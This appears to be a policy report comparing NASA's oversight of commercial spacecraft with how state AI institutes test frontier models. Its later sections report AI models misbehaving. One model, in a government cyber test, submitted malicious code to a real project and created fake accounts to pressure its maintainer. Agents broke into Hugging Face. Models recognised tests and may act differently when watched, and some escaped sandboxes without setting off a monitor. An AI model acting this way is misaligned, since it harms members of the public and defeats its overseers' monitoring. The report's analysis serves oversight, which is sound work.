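In an invented example, a developer claims that its safeguards block help with biological weapons. In a hazard report, the hazard would be that the model gives someone useful help with such weapons. One cause is a user who disguises a dangerous request as harmless. The control is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The verification is a test in which the developer's own experts tried to get past the classifier and failed.

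| Triage question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone already identified a risk connected with this cause? | Yes | Disguised requests are a familiar way around safeguards |
| Does a statistical safety analysis identify one? | Unknown | The developer has no such analysis |
| Is the control complicated or difficult? | Yes | It has to separate dangerous requests from ordinary biology in every product that uses the model |
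| Is it new to the industry? | Yes | Developers have used such classifiers for only a few years |
| Does the developer lack a record of doing this successfully? | Yes | An earlier classifier had a long gap in its coverage |
| Does a specialist see a high risk that it will go wrong? | Unknown | Nobody at the institute has studied it yet |

The fifth answer has a precedent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity professionals, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier for chemical and biological dangers had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. It then revised its past assessment of that risk upward.

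An item with at least two yes answers goes to NASA's scorecard, and this one has four. If the scorecard made a check mandatory, the institute could choose among NASA's four kinds of check.

| Check | What it would involve | Could the British institute do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | Reading the developer's test results and the logs of when the classifier was running | The results, if the developer shares them; probably not the logs |
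| Process witness | Watching the developer's experts attack the classifier | Only by special invitation |
| Product examination | Attacking the classifier, then testing the model with it switched off | Yes, if the developer submits the model and allows both |
| Process audit | Confirming that the classifier stays on in every product, month after month | Only from outside, by sending test requests to products it can use |

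The process audit would have the best chance of catching a gap that lasted eleven months. A test before release would miss any gap that opened afterward. Regular test requests from outside might find one, but only in a product the institute thought to try, and a developer may make special versions for particular customers. A proper audit would need continuing access to the developer's logs.

A spacecraft company can test a valve by pressurizing it and measuring the leak, but nobody can responsibly test an AI model by asking a novice to make a real weapon with its help. Testers use safer tasks instead, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a well-motivated attacker could. If its experts failed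 to get past the classifier, that would be some evidence for the developer's claim, but a more patient attacker might still succeed.

The example shows a problem with borrowing NASA's questions. Almost every safeguard on a frontier model is both complicated and new, so it would already get two yes answers. Nearly all the safeguards would then go to the scorecard, and the triage would save little work. NASA could use the questions to sort controls because much of a spacecraft consists of things that aerospace companies have built before. An institute would do better to ask how bad a failure would be and what has changed since the last model it tested. It could then pick a few of the remaining controls at random, which would also keep a developer from preparing only for the checks it expected.

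### Grading a whole audit

Brundage and colleagues propose grading AI audits by how much confidence they can support. They describe four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Feasible, as judged in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from outside, with certain safeguards on or off, and a little internal information | Yes |
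| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | By about mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | No |

They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The British institute's pre-release tests look most like the first level. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes well beyond that level.

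Much of this resembles NASA's practice. Greater danger justifies closer scrutiny, and auditors at the second level repeat a sample of the developer's tests, much as NASA's engineers sometimes built their own models to check a company's analysis. The auditors' conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. This is stricter than NASA's rule, under which a certificate stands until someone decides that a change is significant.

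The main difference is that NASA scored each control separately, whereas an assurance level applies to an entire audit, preferably of the whole company. NASA's staff could therefore examine one valve closely and only read the records for another. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for the broader scope, since an audit can find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled and miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. But a single grade can hide the fact that nobody examined a particular safeguard. An institute could use an assurance level to set how much its staff may see and a scorecard to decide where they spend their time.

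The highest level is also meant to rule out serious deception by the company. NASA's procedure was better suited to finding honest mistakes, and a well-forged test record might have passed a record review. At every level, the auditor gives only an opinion, and companies can release a model without waiting for it.

### Written answers to findings

Kennedy wanted companies to answer NASA's serious concerns in writing instead of being free to ignore them.

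Developers and evaluators have sometimes done this informally. Because Anthropic wanted METR to review its 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, METR was able to obtain further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

An institute could start this practice with little more than a change to its agreements. It would number its findings, ask the developer to name someone to answer them, and set a deadline before the planned release. The developer could reply that it had fixed the problem, commit to fixing it by a certain date, or explain why it disagreed. If the developer reported a fix, the institute would repeat the test.

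Lawyers would probably write the answers. A company that expects its words to be used in court will admit as little as it can, and its engineers may stop talking frankly to evaluators. Limiting the duty to serious findings and exempting ordinary technical conversation would help. Even a vague answer proves that the developer knew about the problem on a particular date and gives the institute a reason to look again.

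### Classifying incidents

With Starliner, NASA was slow to declare a mishap and at first let the program involved investigate itself.

Outside investigators got to one of this year's AI incidents much faster. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, the month after it happened. But Anthropic published its own assessment of the four break-ins by its models.

The British institute has had an incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and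 organizations. The institute reported the incident on August 4 and no longer turns on internet access by default. Anthropic published its analysis on October 23, alongside a separate report on the institute's website.

Both organizations were open about what had happened. But Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had designed the test, so each had a reason to examine the other's part more closely than its own. NASA failed with Starliner to meet the standard that a program involved in an incident should not lead the investigation. The institute was involved in this incident, so by that standard someone else should have led the investigation. An institute therefore needs to choose an outside investigator in advance, perhaps its counterpart in another country.

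It also needs a definition that leaves little room for argument. NASA's $2 million threshold would work poorly for AI, because a break-in may do almost no financial damage and still show that a model doesn't stay within its limits. An institute could instead treat any unauthorized action by a model on a real outside system as serious until an investigator finds otherwise. All the incidents above would have met that test as soon as someone noticed them, but the rule would not have helped with the break-in that Anthropic took seven months to notice.

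A rule this strict could punish honesty, since a developer that searches its records carefully will report more of its serious incidents. Early accounts of an incident are also often wrong. The label should therefore be provisional and determine only who investigates and who must keep the evidence.

### What an agreement can deliver and what needs a law

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that these systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: a capable institution, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. An agreement between an institute and a willing developer can supply much of the first three but little enforcement, because the developer can leave.

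| Practice | What a voluntary agreement could deliver | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to suppliers and problem reports | Records from willing developers, and from suppliers that accept the same terms | Records from those that refuse, and penalties for concealment |
| Embedded staff and a separate office | Workspace, systems and direct conversations | Access that the developer cannot withdraw, and an official with power to act |
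| Hazard reports | A common format, and comments on each report | Power to reject a report and delay a release |
| Risk-ranked checks | Checks that the developer agrees to | The institute's own choice of checks, including after release |
| Written answers | A promise to reply by a deadline | Penalties for silence or false replies |
| Incident investigation | Prompt reports and an invited investigator | Power to secure evidence and question unwilling witnesses |

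Governments could introduce the measures in the right-hand column separately. A legal duty to answer findings would interfere with developers much less than a power to delay releases. In the strongest option that Mitch and colleagues describe, a new government institute would inspect developers and run its own test attacks on their systems. It could then require corrective action plans, impose penalties or suspend operations. They expect this option to give the most security and to cost the industry the most. They write about protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, but an institute could use the same tools to follow up other dangers.

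They also describe a middle course, in which the government lets developers sell to federal agencies only if they meet its standards. This is closest to NASA's position, because NASA's power over Boeing and SpaceX came mainly from contracts to buy flights. The weakness is that participation is voluntary. If the terms were too demanding, a developer with enough other customers could give up its government business and release its models without the checks.

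## Where the comparison with spaceflight fails

NASA's method depended on the government being the customer and being able to refuse to fly. Boeing has never flown Starliner for anyone but NASA, whereas an AI developer that gives up government business can still sell its models to everyone else. The method also rested on five other assumptions that people in spaceflight seldom had to state. NASA could write its requirements before the companies finished their vehicles. A valve leaked the same amount whether or not anyone was measuring. The certified design stayed much the same, and its use began at a launch. The people at risk were a few trained astronauts who had agreed to go. NASA also employed engineers who understood spacecraft about as well as the companies did.

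Spaceflight fell short of all six at times, so AI differs in degree. On some of them the difference is very large.

### Refusing to buy

A state AI institute does not buy the systems it evaluates, so it cannot put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy. NASA was a customer and could refuse, although it often needed what it was buying. For nine years it could get astronauts to the space station only on Soyuz, and it kept paying Boeing after Starliner's failures because it wanted two providers. Even so, in the summer of 2024 it was able to send Starliner home without its crew.

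NASA also had its own reasons to care about safety. Its employees would be sitting in the capsule, so safety was part of what it was buying. A tax office that buys a model to draft letters, however, has no particular reason to worry that another customer might get the same model to help with a pathogen. Governments could pool their purchases and attach safety conditions to them, but the officials who sign the contracts would mostly be buying the product for reasons other than safety.

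The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far the Pentagon's wants can diverge from an institute's. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after the government refused any restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models. In August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

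The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An AI institute would normally want a developer to have that ability, because the developer needs it to repair a safeguard or withdraw a dangerous model.

A defender of the Pentagon could fairly say that any buyer may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and that the military never claimed to be testing Claude for public safety. That is the problem with relying on purchases, because the buyer can use its power for whatever it wants. The power may not be very strong either, since Anthropic released new models that November while the designation was still in force.

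A statute looks like the better substitute because it could let officials delay a model on stated safety grounds, regardless of who its customers are, and give the developer a right of appeal. But a broadly worded law can be misused as easily as a contract. Sexton asks whether Anthropic's falling-out with the Pentagon made the administration more likely to issue the June order against Fable 5, though nobody has shown that it did.

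### Requirements written in advance

NASA could require a capsule to be able to carry its crew away from a failing rocket and expect that requirement to still make sense ten years later, but the British AI Security Institute (AISI) has had trouble keeping a test useful for ten months.

The clearest evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

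AISI warned at the time that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber specialists, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved it. The Zero Energy figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

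| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

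These results do not mean that the models could break into any well-defended network. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular, another tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range of defenses. But the speed of the models' improvement is hard to dispute. If an institute had made The Last Ones a formal requirement in April, only one model would have reached the threshold. By December all the leading models would presumably have reached it, and the test would have been little help in identifying the most dangerous one.

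A good test result also means something different for a model. A capsule that exceeds its escape requirement is safer, but a model that does better on a cyber range is both more useful to people who defend networks and more dangerous in the hands of people who attack them. An institute therefore can't just set a minimum score, and a maximum would penalize the ability that many customers are paying for.

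One way around this is to fix the requirement and let the tests change. NASA did roughly that when it specified what an escape system must do and let each company propose how to prove it. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability in this way. A model reaches that level if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. This definition will still apply after a model beats a particular cyber range. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the level.

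However, OpenAI wrote the definition, and someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many". In its first year, the AI Security Institute hoped to define dangerous thresholds itself and specify in advance which test results would cross them. That would bring it closer to NASA's practice, provided it kept replacing the tests used for each threshold.

NASA's requirements were less settled than they look. The agency was still refining them while the companies designed their capsules, and its officials later disagreed about which model of orbital debris to use to estimate the crew's odds of survival. The estimated danger from debris rose several-fold between April and December, although the debris itself had not become that much more dangerous.

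### A subject that may notice the test

AI models can recognize signs that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

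A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and believing it need not change what the model does. But some invented numbers show why testers worry. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, but never when it has considered that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96 percent of test runs and hardly ever in real work, it will misbehave in only 5 percent of the remaining 4 percent of test runs. Testers would expect to see two cases in a thousand runs, while a thousand real tasks would produce about fifty.

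Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. Anthropic has looked for signs with tools that read some of the model's internal activity. In its automated audit, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10, which means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for its predecessors Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has provided little estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. This matters because a high score could reflect a harmless choice, such as mentioning that the setup looks artificial, or a worrying one, such as leaving a password alone because someone might be watching.

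Internal access could help an institute most when a model may recognize that it is being tested. With the right tools, testers can try to suppress that recognition, run the test again and compare the results. They can also study records of ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic found its fourth break-in among the kind of transcripts an outsider would need to request.

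Reading a model's written reasoning, which private evaluators already do, may become less useful. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models in AISI's tests was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can also leave more out of the record. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing and monitoring might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

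AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

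Evaluation awareness undermines good test results more than bad ones. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cyber testing in July, it often reasoned that they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They found that the model gave invalid justifications for this belief and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An institute that follows this advice can still use a test to identify a dangerous model, but a clean result would reassure it less than a clean leak test reassured NASA.

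Spacecraft tests have a milder version of the problem. A test stand never reproduces a flight exactly, but only the people involved, not the hardware, can recognize a test and act differently. Workers may take extra care when NASA's staff come to watch, especially since the company has to tell NASA about the test in advance. NASA guarded against this by reading records from days when its staff weren't there. An institute would need to do something similar, with far more records to read.

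### When does a model launch?

AI models change more often than certified spacecraft, and they can change without getting a new name. Some weeks after its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. The Decoder reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three.

With only ten attempts each, that improvement is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large in favor of the newer one nearly one time in five. The newer version's completion of AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence, because the older one had failed to complete it. An approval based on the first test would have covered a noticeably less capable model than the one Anthropic then gave its partners.

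A model can also become more dangerous without being changed. The AI Security Institute listed events that should prompt another test. The developer controls some of these, such as a major update, a link to web search or a service that lets customers train the model further. Others depend on outside programmers, who may publish better software for running models as agents or a new way around their safeguards. NASA did not have to consider whether software published by outsiders would make Dragon more powerful.

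NASA's rules for changes offer a partial answer. An institute could tie its findings to one version of a model and one set of safeguards, repeat a few quick tests after every change, and run the full set again after a large one. But NASA did not always keep up with changes to Antares and the Falcon 9, even though they came over months or years, and an institute might have to deal with several developers' updates at once.

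The starting date is a harder problem. Developers use their best models for their own coding and research before releasing them. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model was less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. If so, an institute that concentrates on the release date starts work after the more dangerous period has begun.

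AISI seems to agree that the timing has shifted. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices meant to manage those risks. AISI proposed to help write better practices but was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

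The obvious remedy is to treat a model's first internal use as the launch, since the companies already check their models at that point. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its staff use it, and Anthropic has its own review. An institute could ask to see the evidence beforehand and attend these reviews, as NASA's staff attended tests. It would have no vote, and it would have to trust the company about when internal use began. That date may be unclear anyway, because researchers can start giving small tasks to a model that is still in training.

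Spacecraft, like AI models, can be dangerous before launch. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967 during a rehearsal on the launch pad, and a Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand in 2019. But a company can clear everyone away from a test stand, while a model connected to the internet is harder to isolate, as OpenAI discovered when its agents got into Hugging Face.

### People who never agreed to fly

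Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were trained test pilots who knew that Starliner was experimental. NASA and Boeing didn't know how badly its thrusters would perform, so the pilots couldn't have known either, but both pilots had volunteered for that kind of risk. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July had not agreed to take any risk.

In the worst case from that incident, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but a government test had reached members of the public.

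AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterward. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Spacecraft testers also have to keep bystanders at a distance, but it is easier to see where the danger is at a launch pad than in a cyber test.

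The acceptable odds of a disaster depend on how many people it could kill. NASA could set a limit of 1 in 270 because the loss would be terrible but small, and because the people at risk had consented. For a crew of four, that limit allows about one death every 68 missions, assuming every disaster kills the whole crew. At the same odds, an AI release that might kill a million people in the worst case would have an expected toll of about 3,700 deaths. No public body could defend that. It would need a much stricter limit, which would be much harder to verify, and NASA couldn't verify even its own limit from early flights.

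Large groups can consent to risk through their legislatures. Legislatures accept risks on the public's behalf when they allow chemical plants and airliners, and they usually require some public information in return. That is a reason to publish more about AI tests than NASA had to publish about valves. This kind of consent works less well when the people at risk live in another country. British voters have no say in an American release, and users around the world lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an order from Washington. Joint testing by the two institutes lets each government learn some of what the other has found, but doesn't give either a say in the other's decisions.

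Rockets also endanger bystanders. Antares fell back beside its pad in 2014 without injuring anyone, and debris from Columbia came down across Texas and Louisiana. In the United States, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, licenses commercial launches to protect the public, so NASA could concentrate on its astronauts and cargo. An AI institute's job is closer to the aviation agency's, but the institute cannot grant or refuse licenses.

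### Knowing as much as the company

NASA had been flying people in space for half a century before it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry its astronauts. When it doubted SpaceX's explanation for the loss of a Falcon 9, it had a test chamber built and checked an alternative explanation. Even after the staff losses of 2025, it had roughly 14,000 civil servants, though only a small share of them work on commercial crew.

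Neither AI institute has built a frontier model. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research, and it has shown it can build demanding tests and investigate its own failures. The American institute is weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

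CAISI's staff now report to the White House, which has raised doubts about their independence. The shift began in the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help run the agency, and that three of its senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. The agency has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NASA's technical authorities had to be independent of the program manager, who had a launch date to meet. A tester who reports to political staff seems to have no equivalent protection. An institute with no power to stop a model also loses much of its influence if it stops publishing.

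Money is part of the difficulty. The extra parachute tests that NASA had funded for two capsules by April 2018 cost about four times CAISI's present annual budget. Even the larger budget Sexton proposes would be a small sum for following several developers closely. Both institutes also compete with the developers for the same small group of specialists, and the developers can offer shares on top of salaries that a civil service would struggle to match.

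Computing power limits some kinds of work much more than others. At the median cost, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000, which any government can afford. The five months of skilled work needed to build the range were harder to obtain. Training a frontier model to see how a dangerous behavior develops takes far more computing power, and an institute would probably have to use the developer's computers.

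*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the capacity to check AI is not keeping pace with what AI can do. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardized testing tools to close the gap. Shared tools would spare each institute from building everything itself. But they would also let developers practice on the test, and present evidence suggests that a fixed test might stop being useful within a year.

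Access to government secrets gives the institutes an advantage over the developers on some of the dangers. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the country's defense science agencies. With this access, the government may be better placed than NASA was with the old Antares engine. The developers understand the models themselves better than the government does, but even they don't fully understand them.
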